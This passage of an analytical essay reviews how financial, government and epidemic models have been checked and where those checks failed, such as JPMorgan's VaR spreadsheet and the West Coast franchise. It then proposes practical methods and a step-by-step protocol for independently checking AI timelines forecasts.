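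That model calculated value at risk (VaR), here the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 5% of days. In January 2012 the office's VaR went over its limit and helped push the whole bank over its own. A new model, already in development, was expected to produce a lower figure. The bank approved it at the end of the month, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which brought it back within its limit even though the office had sold nothing.

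The new model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff moved data between them by copying and pasting. One formula was supposed to express the change in a rate relative to the average of its old and new values. It divided by their sum instead:

> intended: (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)
>
> used: (new − old) / (new + old)

If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended formula gives a change of 9.5% and the faulty one gives 4.8%. The error halves every change and therefore the measured volatility. The task force could not establish how many instruments the error affected or when it entered the spreadsheet, so it is unclear how much of the fall in VaR came from this mistake rather than from the new method.

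JPMorgan's separate model review group described the manual process as prone to error, but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate it, which the office never did. The reviewers also accepted a very limited back-test, which covered some of the trading days in a two-month period, after the model's developer told them there was not enough data for a longer one. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had sped up their work under pressure from the office and become more willing to overlook operational flaws.

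A fuller back-test should have exposed an error of this size. If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, halving a correct VaR raises the share of days with losses above the VaR figure from 5% to about 20.5%. In a year of 250 trading days, that is about 51 such days instead of 12 or 13. Even in 40 days, the expected number is eight instead of two. This calculation assumes that the error halved the whole figure, which nobody has established, but it shows that checking a bank's risk model against daily results can quickly reveal a large fault, whatever its cause.

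SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months when the bank approved the model. The reviewers were formally independent of the developers and had the power to reject the model, but they did not use it. The people pressing for approval benefited from a lower VaR estimate, so they were poorly placed to question it. In May 2012 the bank abandoned the model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

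The faulty model was decisive for whether the office was within its VaR limit, but less clearly decisive for the trades. A correct VaR would have given managers another warning, but the Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's various risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and managers mostly raised the limits or ignored the breaches.

The case is good evidence that compulsory validation can fail, but it does not show how often, because banks rarely publish the models their validators reject.

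### Audits that lenders require

In project finance, lenders fund toll roads, power stations and similar works and are repaid from the income these later earn. They usually have little or no claim on the other assets of the companies behind the project, so they depend heavily on the model that forecasts this income. Before releasing any money, they normally require a report from an independent model auditor. The borrower usually pays for the report, but the auditor also takes on a duty to the lenders.

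The auditor reads the model's formulas and checks that they are logical and consistent. The auditor also compares the model with the loan agreement, the main contracts and the tax and accounting rules, and reruns cases such as lower revenue or higher interest rates to see whether the results change as they should. The audit usually does not assess whether the assumptions are realistic. Lenders use technical, traffic or market advisers for that and accept the remaining risk themselves.

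A hypothetical toll road shows how much this leaves out. The model forecasts annual revenue of £200 million, running costs of £70 million and debt payments of £100 million. The lenders require income after running costs to be at least 1.2 times the debt payments.

| Case | Income after costs | Multiple of debt payments | Would a model audit catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | £130 million | 1.30 | |
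| A formula had omitted £15 million of maintenance | £115 million | 1.15 | Probably |
| Drivers bring in 10% less than forecast | £110 million | 1.10 | No |

Either error would make the loan fail, so both are decisive. The second, an overestimate of traffic, is also common. In Robert Bain's 2009 study of about a hundred toll roads, traffic averaged roughly 77% of the forecast. A clean audit report is therefore weak evidence that lenders to a project like this one will be repaid.

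The auditor's report names the parties who may rely on it and normally caps the compensation they can claim if the auditor missed an error. If an assumption such as a traffic forecast turns out wrong, investors and lenders bear the loss. Auditors therefore have a financial reason to find faulty formulas, unlike most reviewers of research or AI forecasts, but no such reason to question the assumptions.

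Lawrence and Lee's report on Mercer's 30 models is still the best available evidence of what these audits achieve. The repeated revisions show that audits change models, but they don't show how many errors the auditors missed, or how many loans would have been larger, smaller or refused without the corrections.

### The West Coast franchise

Britain's best-known modelling failure in government occurred in the Department for Transport's 2012 competition for the right to run trains on the West Coast Main Line between London and Scotland. A rail operator's ticket income depends heavily on the economy, as the law firm Mills & Reeve's *West Coast* (2013) explains. The department therefore required each bidder's parent company to provide a subordinated loan facility, money that the operator would forfeit if it walked away from the franchise. The size of the loan depended on how risky the bid looked.

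Officials calculated the size of the loans with the GDP Resilience Model, which estimated how revenue would respond to a weaker economy. Its results were in constant prices, which exclude inflation. Officials treated them as cash amounts, a units error like the one that led NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft, and so made the loans too small.

The bidders' forecasts and the GDP Resilience Model also made different assumptions about how revenue responds to GDP. According to an appendix to the Department for Transport's *The Laidlaw Inquiry Report*, the bidders' risk-adjusted forecasts assumed that revenue changes by 1.8% for every 1% change in GDP, a figure from an older edition of the industry's forecasting handbook. The GDP Resilience Model used 1.4%, from a newer edition. If GDP falls 5% below forecast, revenue falls by 9% on the first assumption and 7% on the second. Someone would have to compare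 the documents to find this discrepancy, because checking the formulas would not reveal it.

The department chose FirstGroup, and Virgin, which had run the line since the 1990s, challenged the decision in court. Officials discovered the flaws while preparing their defence, and the government cancelled the competition on 3 October 2012. A rival with a strong reason to look for mistakes did more to expose them than the department's own controls. Out-Law News reported that reimbursing the four bidders would cost about £40 million.

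The competition had problems that better formulas alone would not have fixed. According to Local Government Lawyer, the initial findings of Sam Laidlaw, the businessman who led the inquiry, were that officials knew bidders could not see how the department set the loans and had decided to accept the risk of a legal challenge. In *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, blamed unclear responsibilities, stretched resources and weak governance as well as inadequate quality assurance. The NAO did not say how large the loans should have been. The errors were therefore decisive for whether the award could stand, but they do not show that another bidder should have won.

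### From the Macpherson review to the Aqua Book

The government responded by asking Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to review how departments check their models. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) recommended that every "business-critical" model have appropriate checks and a single senior owner. It also recommended that officials who submit results to support an important decision describe how thoroughly experts have examined the model, and say so if there was no time for proper checks.

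Much of the review concerned the conditions in which analysts work. Several organisations told Macpherson's team that analysts must be able to refuse when decision-makers want more certainty than a model can support. At regular meetings in one department, each modeller described an error and explained what had gone wrong. Such practices may help analysts withstand the kind of pressure under which JPMorgan's reviewers failed, but the team reported no measurements of their effect. The review gives no error rate because the team did not assess individual models.

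The review matched the depth of checking to the risk. The National Audit Office's *Framework to review models* (2016) reproduces the review's scale, which starts with developer testing and version control, moves to review by colleagues and then by outsiders, and ends with a full external audit for complex models behind major decisions.

The Aqua Book gave more detailed guidance in 2015, separating verification from validation and calling for independent review. A cross-government task force revised it, and the current edition is *The AQuA Book* (2025), from the Government Analysis Function, the civil service's network of analysts. In September 2025 the government added a *Quality assurance maturity model* (2025), a scale on which departments can rate their own practice. Self-assessment may help a department improve, but it has the same weakness as developers testing their own code.

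### How far departments comply

The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) is the most thorough test of these reforms. Auditors surveyed 17 departments, which had 962 business-critical models in total, and looked closely at 12 models in four departments. They found that guidance and governance had improved, but nobody was clearly responsible for standards across government, and departments used at least six definitions of "business-critical".

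A second analyst usually checked the calculations, but most of these reviewers worked in the same team as the developer, and some had also helped build or run the model. Departments blamed this limited independence on a shortage of skilled people and on gaps in documentation that made models hard for outsiders to understand. Officials also told the auditors that the people who commission models sometimes allow too little time and money for checks.

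Outsiders could seldom fill the gap. The auditors searched for public information on 75 models from the four departments:

| Publicly available | Models (of 75) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 |
| Results | 24 |
| Method | 17 |
| Assumptions | 14 |
| Input data | 12 |
| Details of uncertainty | 4 |
| The model itself | 0 |

By this standard, the AI Futures Project, which published the code of its timelines model, was more open than any of the four departments.

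*The Macpherson Review Progress After 5 Years* measured progress only by checking whether departments' annual reports said the department had a suitable quality assurance framework, and found a slight improvement. This measure is imperfect because a department can have a good framework without mentioning it, or mention one that its analysts ignore.

While auditing one department's accounts for 2020–21, the NAO found mistakes of £800 million and £45 million in the calculations of two forecasting models. The modelling teams had reviewed both calculations, but nobody independent had checked them before the audit. The department corrected the figures before it published its accounts. This is the clearest case of an outside check catching large errors that insiders had missed, although it is unknown whether any decision depended on the numbers. The NAO says it regularly finds errors in departments'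 models, but it does not report how many models it examined, so there is no error rate to compare with the spreadsheet audits.

Poor inputs caused problems that checking formulas would not have prevented. The Ministry of Defence planned to save money by selling land and buildings, but based its first forecasts on assumptions that proved unachievable. Expected savings fell by 73% between 2016 and 2021. The National Audit Office doubted whether the benefits would still have exceeded the costs if the ministry had counted every relevant cost and allowed properly for risk, which makes this close to a decisive input error. In 2020 the government's test-and-trace service underestimated September demand for COVID-19 tests, and people waited longer for results.

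Departments also tended to give decision-makers a single best estimate. When analysts did examine uncertainty, they often only varied the main assumptions, and the auditors found little evidence that departments used the results in their plans.

A few departments had found ways to cope with the shortage of reviewers. At HM Revenue & Customs, the tax authority, a team independently reviews a small sample of high-impact models each year. The Department for Work and Pensions rebuilt some of its models in more widely used software so that more staff could work on them. If the tax authority chose the sample at random and published the results, it would have the first real estimate of how often important government models are wrong.

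## Which checks would work for AI forecasts

No regulator, lender or finance ministry makes AI forecasters check their models. The checks most likely to happen are therefore those that a small group has the resources to run or that outsiders can run without permission, and some of these take only minutes.

### Rebuilding the model from its description

In an independent rebuild, a second modeller rewrites the program from the published description, without looking at the original code, and compares the results. If the results differ, either one of the programs contains a mechanical error or the description contains a reporting error.

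Separate implementations of the same analysis often disagree. When replicators rebuilt analyses in economics and political science, more than half differed from the original, though mostly in minor ways. In the early 1990s, Les Hatton and Andy Roberts ran the same seismic data through nine commercial packages that were supposed to do the same calculations. The disagreement between the packages' outputs grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code.

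Two programs can agree and both be wrong. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately from one specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent.

Rebuilding the April 2025 AI 2027 timelines model from its write-up would have reproduced its nine-month bug, because the write-up described the same faulty formula as the code. It would, however, have revealed that the program never used the S-shaped curve described in the write-up. Modellers can make bugs like the first one visible by adding a few hand-calculated values to the description. If the write-up had included the intended speed-up halfway to a superhuman coder, anyone running the code would have seen that it gave a much higher one.

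A skilled person can probably rebuild a model of a few hundred lines in a few days. An AI coding agent can do it faster, but it must not have access to the original code. Missing data is less of an obstacle than it was, because Sun and Xiao's software can automatically recover numbers from many charts in PDF files to three or four significant figures.

AI forecasting has only partial examples of this check. A commenter rebuilt Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence. METR's eight-parameter model is a simplification of the AI Futures Model rather than a second version of it.

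### Tests at extreme values

When a model's code is public, anyone can set an input to an absurd value and see whether the output responds sensibly. This test takes minutes and catches specification errors that make an important input irrelevant, as well as some mechanical errors. The April 2025 model fails three such tests. The first two rows use only its accelerating curve, without random sampling or automated research.

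| Test | Sensible result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes | A much later date | 8 months later |
| Raise the required horizon from 1.5 months to 10 years | A much later date | 8 months later |
| Run the formula for AI's research speed-up backwards by half the journey to a superhuman coder | A speed-up slightly above 1 | 0.40 |

The result in the last row implies that early AI tools slowed research by 60%. That would have given outsiders a reason to suspect the bug even though the code matched the write-up.

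It is reasonable to object that nobody meant the model to start from 15 nanoseconds if its developers publish the range of inputs for which they think it works, as British bank supervisors require. The objection does not apply to a failure within that range.

The AI Futures Project already publishes its code, but a Reddit user ran the nanosecond test. A forecasting group that stores such tests with its code can run them automatically after every revision, which helps with models that change every few months.

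### Varying all the inputs together

Sensitivity analysis usually changes one input at a time, which can hide how much an input matters. Suppose a modeller assumes that AI needs a billion times today's effective compute. The modeller also assumes that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each double every year, but that algorithms can improve only 1,000-fold in total.

| Change | Years until AI arrives |
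|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Algorithms improve 4-fold a year | 20 |
| No limit on algorithmic progress | 15 |
| Both | 10 |

Changing only the rate makes it seem unimportant, because with either rate, algorithms reach the limit long before AI arrives. Changing both the rate and the limit halves the forecast. Bio Anchors had a similar limit.

A global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once, over thousands of runs, and calculates how much of the variation in the result comes from each input and each combination of inputs. It identifies the inputs where an error could be decisive, so reviewers can concentrate on those, but it does not find the errors itself. For a small model, it takes minutes of computing and perhaps a day or two of human work.

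The AI Futures Project already draws its uncertain parameters at random, so it has most of the runs it would need for a sensitivity analysis. But that analysis covers only inputs that are in the model. The April 2025 model had no input for diminishing returns to research, so varying its inputs would not have revealed the omission.

### What the CovidSim checks confirmed

The best-known public check of a forecasting model was of CovidSim, the epidemic simulation of Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. In March 2020 the team projected about 510,000 COVID-19 deaths in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything to slow the virus. The code, thousands of lines long, was not public then. After the team released a cleaned-up version in April, programmers criticized its quality and pointed out that two runs with the same random seed could give different results.

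Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then reran the simulation and got numbers mostly within 5% of those in the March report. *Nature* ran a headline saying that the simulation "gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts". Eglen's rerun ruled out a serious reporting error, but he had not examined whether the simulation's assumptions about the disease were right.

The report got one important assumption wrong. Its main estimate was that each infected person would infect 2.4 others if nothing changed. Ken Rice and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh reran the model for a paper in the *BMJ* and found that it would have forecast the epidemic well with a value of about 3.5. Over five rounds of infection, or about a month at the report's 6.5 days per round, cases grow 80-fold at 2.4 and 525-fold at 3.5.

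Wouter Edeling and colleagues ran a sensitivity analysis of CovidSim in 2021. They identified the 19 of its 940 parameters that affected the results most, and found that the model could magnify uncertainty in its inputs up to threefold. The analysis was a far better guide than the code check to how much users should trust the forecast, but it came a year after the decisions.

A reader who sees that a forecast was "checked" may assume that someone tested all of it, and so trust it more than the check justifies. Anyone who checks an AI forecast should therefore publish a list of what they tested and what they didn't, and avoid a general verdict.

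### Several models, one set of inputs

Climate scientists have compared their models systematically since 1995 through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. Each group runs the same experiments on its own model, such as increasing carbon dioxide by 1% a year. In the project's sixth round, the models' estimates of the eventual warming from doubling carbon dioxide ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C. Because the groups used the same inputs, the spread came from differences between the models.

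AI forecasters have mostly varied the inputs while keeping the models the same. The AI 2027 timelines forecast ran three sets of inputs through the same models, which showed how much the inputs mattered but did not test the models' shared structure for errors.

Suppose one group's model gives 2030 and another's gives 2036. If the first model gives 2034 with the second group's inputs, four of the six years' difference come from the inputs and two from the models' structure. The groups can then focus their discussion on the inputs, which account for most of the gap. As with the corrections to Reinhart and Rogoff, the split can depend on which change comes first, so the groups should also run the second model with the first group's inputs.

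Agreeing on definitions would take the most effort. METR's model predicts when AI research will be 99% automated, while the AI Futures Model predicts when AI can replace a company's coding staff, so the two dates are not interchangeable. Running a common set of experiments would probably take each group several days.

Agreement between models is weak evidence if their makers share assumptions. Climate researchers found that models developed from the same earlier model, often with shared code, tend to produce similar results. AI forecasting is a much smaller field, so a comparison would be more useful if it included a model by economists who study innovation and a simple baseline, such as a straight line through past data.

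### Paying people to find errors

A programme at the University of Bern called ERROR pays scientists to look for mistakes in influential papers, much as software companies pay bounties for bugs. Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that reviewers get up to 1,000 Swiss francs for each paper they check, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs depending on how serious the errors are. The programme has 250,000 francs for four years, or about 2,500 francs for each of the 100 or so reviews it plans.

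Elson's *The ERROR project* (2025) reports that the project had published four reviews by July 2025, one of which found a major error that affected a core conclusion. With only four reviews, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%. The project also reviews only papers whose authors agree and supply their data and code, which probably excludes many of the weakest papers.

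The 2018 paper with the major error linked police use of lethal force to racial bias in the surrounding region. ERROR recommended a correction, and the paper's authors responded so openly that other scientists praised them as role models. One researcher thought the mistake was probably the common one of trying to control for population by dividing the outcome by it. If so, it was a specification error, which rerunning the code would not have revealed.

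The AI Futures Project's bounty programme paid titotal $500 for a critique. If the critique took 50 hours, that was $10 an hour, which is too little to motivate the work. A bounty also pays only when a reviewer finds an error. ERROR's fixed fee is better for models that nobody enjoys reviewing, because reviewers get paid even if a thorough search finds nothing.

Paying reviewers a fixed fee to check a random sample of AI forecasts could also show how often the forecasts contain decisive errors, which nobody has measured. At ERROR's cost per paper, checking 50 forecasts would cost about 125,000 francs, or $145,000. If five of them contained a decisive error, the estimated rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%. Getting forecasters' consent would be less of a problem than in psychology, because several AI forecasters already publish their code.

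### Commissioned expert reviews

Experts can find specification and input errors that no test of the code will reveal. For example, a growth economist would probably have asked why the April 2025 model lacked diminishing returns. Experts are less useful for finding mechanical errors, because they seldom look for them.

Reviews work best when someone commissions them with specific questions. Hundreds of people reviewed AI 2027, but almost none looked at the timelines model. The Unjournal, which pays for public evaluations of research, aims to pay evaluators an average of $450. Finding willing reviewers may be harder than finding the money to pay them. Horizons' *Problems with peer review* (2026) reports that 55% of journal editors in one survey found organising peer review a significant or very significant challenge, and that some sent 30 requests to get two reviews.

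Expert reviews can also leave a forecast as uncertain as before. Carlsmith published reviews of his report on power-seeking AI, and the reviewers' own estimates of the risk ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The reviews were valuable for showing which steps people disputed, but a reader could not use them to decide whether Carlsmith's 5% estimate was an error.

### AI checkers

AI systems are now good at finding errors that have a clear right answer. In May 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* reported that the best model found only 21% of 91 serious errors in published papers, and that about 94% of its error reports were wrong. In recent tests by Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, the best checker caught 99% of errors, though these tests used a different set of papers with one known error each. The lowest cost of catching half of those errors fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

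The 99% may not hold for a forecasting script, because the checkers caught a smaller share of errors when a paper contained several. The simplest way to handle multiple errors is to correct the ones the checker finds and run it again. A person still has to review the flags, because the GPT-5 checker raised false alarms and the checkers' confidence scores were too unreliable to decide when to skip the review.

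It is less clear whether AI can judge if a model has the right structure. In the nearest evidence, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI systems could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals. The best system, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' ratings on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, newer AI systems scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

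With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing but clearly lower than 77%. The differences between AI systems may be noise. The November scores are weak evidence that newer systems have got worse, and no evidence that they have improved.

The human experts reached 77% agreement only after selection. When they first scored the proposals, their estimated agreement was 53%, hardly better than chance. It rose to 68% after they discussed disagreements in pairs and the organisers kept only judgements made with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised it further. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used little reasoning and no web search. Both the researchers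 and Fable 5 might do better with more time.

AI did better in other tests. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), AI systems designed a series of experiments to solve eight given problems in AI research. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best human experts with less than half the computing and at about a thirtieth of the cost. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

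These results fit a division of labour in which AI checks formulas, units, code and agreement with the write-up, and people decide whether the model leaves out something important. AI can still suggest missing factors, because a reviewer can dismiss a bad suggestion in a few minutes. But reviewers should give little weight at present to an AI system's approval of a model's structure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six AI models on real tasks at Epoch AI, which produces much of the data that AI forecasters use. None met the organisation's standard for employees.

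### Scoring short-range predictions

Many of the inputs to AI forecasts can be checked every few months. A timelines model implies values for next quarter's time horizons, training compute, research staff and revenue. Scoring those values reveals input errors, and some specification errors, years before the date the model predicts. This partly answers the strongest objection to testing AI forecasts, which is that AI will automate its own research only once, so nobody can compare repeated forecasts with outcomes as a bank does with daily losses.

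A calibration check needs a fairly large number of predictions. If a forecaster's 80% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, then out of 15 independent predictions, nine or fewer ranges would contain the truth in 60% of cases. A well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly only 6% of the time, so 15 predictions give a useful but imperfect test. If half of them concern compute, as in the AI Futures Project's grading of 2025, they amount to fewer than 15 independent tests.

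Good short-range scores do not guarantee good long-range forecasts. Estee Cramer and colleagues evaluated 27 models that forecast COVID-19 deaths in the United States. About a third did no better than a naive baseline, and errors were three to five times as large at 20 weeks ahead as at one week ahead. Even perfect forecasts of compute and revenue would not test the predicted effect of automated research.

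The AI Futures Project already grades its predictions and publishes the spreadsheet. It could improve the grading by publishing a range for every measurable input in advance and letting an outsider choose the scoring rules. Each round would take about half a day.

### A protocol for a 300-line timelines model

The following plan combines these checks for a script of about 300 lines. The times are rough estimates for a well-organised model.

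| Step | Who | Working days | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim, describe the model and calculate some values by hand | Author | 2 | Description, code, data and source of each input |
| 2. Test extreme values and new random seeds | Author | 0.5 | Tests and results |
| 3. Compare the code with the description using two AI checkers | Author | 0.5 | Every flag and the author's response |
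| 4. Rebuild the model from the description | Outside modeller A | 3 | Second program and a comparison |
| 5. Read the original code separately | Outside modellers A and B | 1 in total | Both lists of errors |
| 6. Vary all inputs together and try other curves | Outside modeller B | 2 | Ranking of inputs and range of dates |
| 7. Review the inputs and assumptions that matter most | Two subject experts | 3 in total | Both reviews |
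| 8. Correct the errors one at a time | Author | 2 | Effect of each correction on the date |
| 9. Register predictions for the next quarter | Author | 0.5, then 0.5 a quarter | Predictions and later scores |

The checks would take 14.5 days in total, including nine days of work by outsiders. At $800 a day, the outside work would cost $7,200. If the author spent 40 days building the model, checking would take 27% of the total time, within the 20% to 40% that Panko recommends for testing spreadsheets.

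The claim in step 1 determines which errors are decisive. If the median date is January 2030 and the author claims that AI will probably automate coding before 2032, only errors that move the median later by about two years can overturn the claim. The author should write down which errors would be decisive before anyone looks for them. For the curve fitting, the author can follow the checklist by Li and colleagues, which covers the form of the equation, the data, the optimisation method and its starting values.

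In step 4, modeller A should write the second program without seeing the original code, then compare the two programs on about 20 sets of made-up inputs before trying the real ones. Starting with made-up inputs prevents either modeller from looking for mistakes only when the forecast date seems wrong. Differences between the programs' results that are larger than random variation need an explanation, even if they barely affect the main forecast.

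Step 5 takes each reader about three hours, in three sittings, at the recommended 100 lines an hour. Because the two read separately, the overlap between their lists of errors gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed.

The experts review the forecast after the sensitivity analysis so that they can concentrate on the three or four assumptions that change the forecast date most. At least one should work outside AI forecasting, and one should doubt the author's conclusion. They should write their reviews separately and then discuss their disagreements, since discussion exposed simple misreadings among the researchers in the TASTE study.

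A full round would take perhaps a month or two, partly because outsiders have other work, and by then a new AI system may have changed the inputs. The author can still publish immediately and clearly label the model as not independently checked. If only the data change, repeating steps 2 and 3 and running both programs on the new inputs is enough, and takes less than a day or two. If the equations change, the model needs another rebuild and another review of the affected assumptions.

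The label on the checked version should be specific, for example, "Two outsiders checked version 1.2. A separate program gave the same median to within a month. Both reviewers thought the assumption that doublings speed up was unsupported, and without it the median is four years later."
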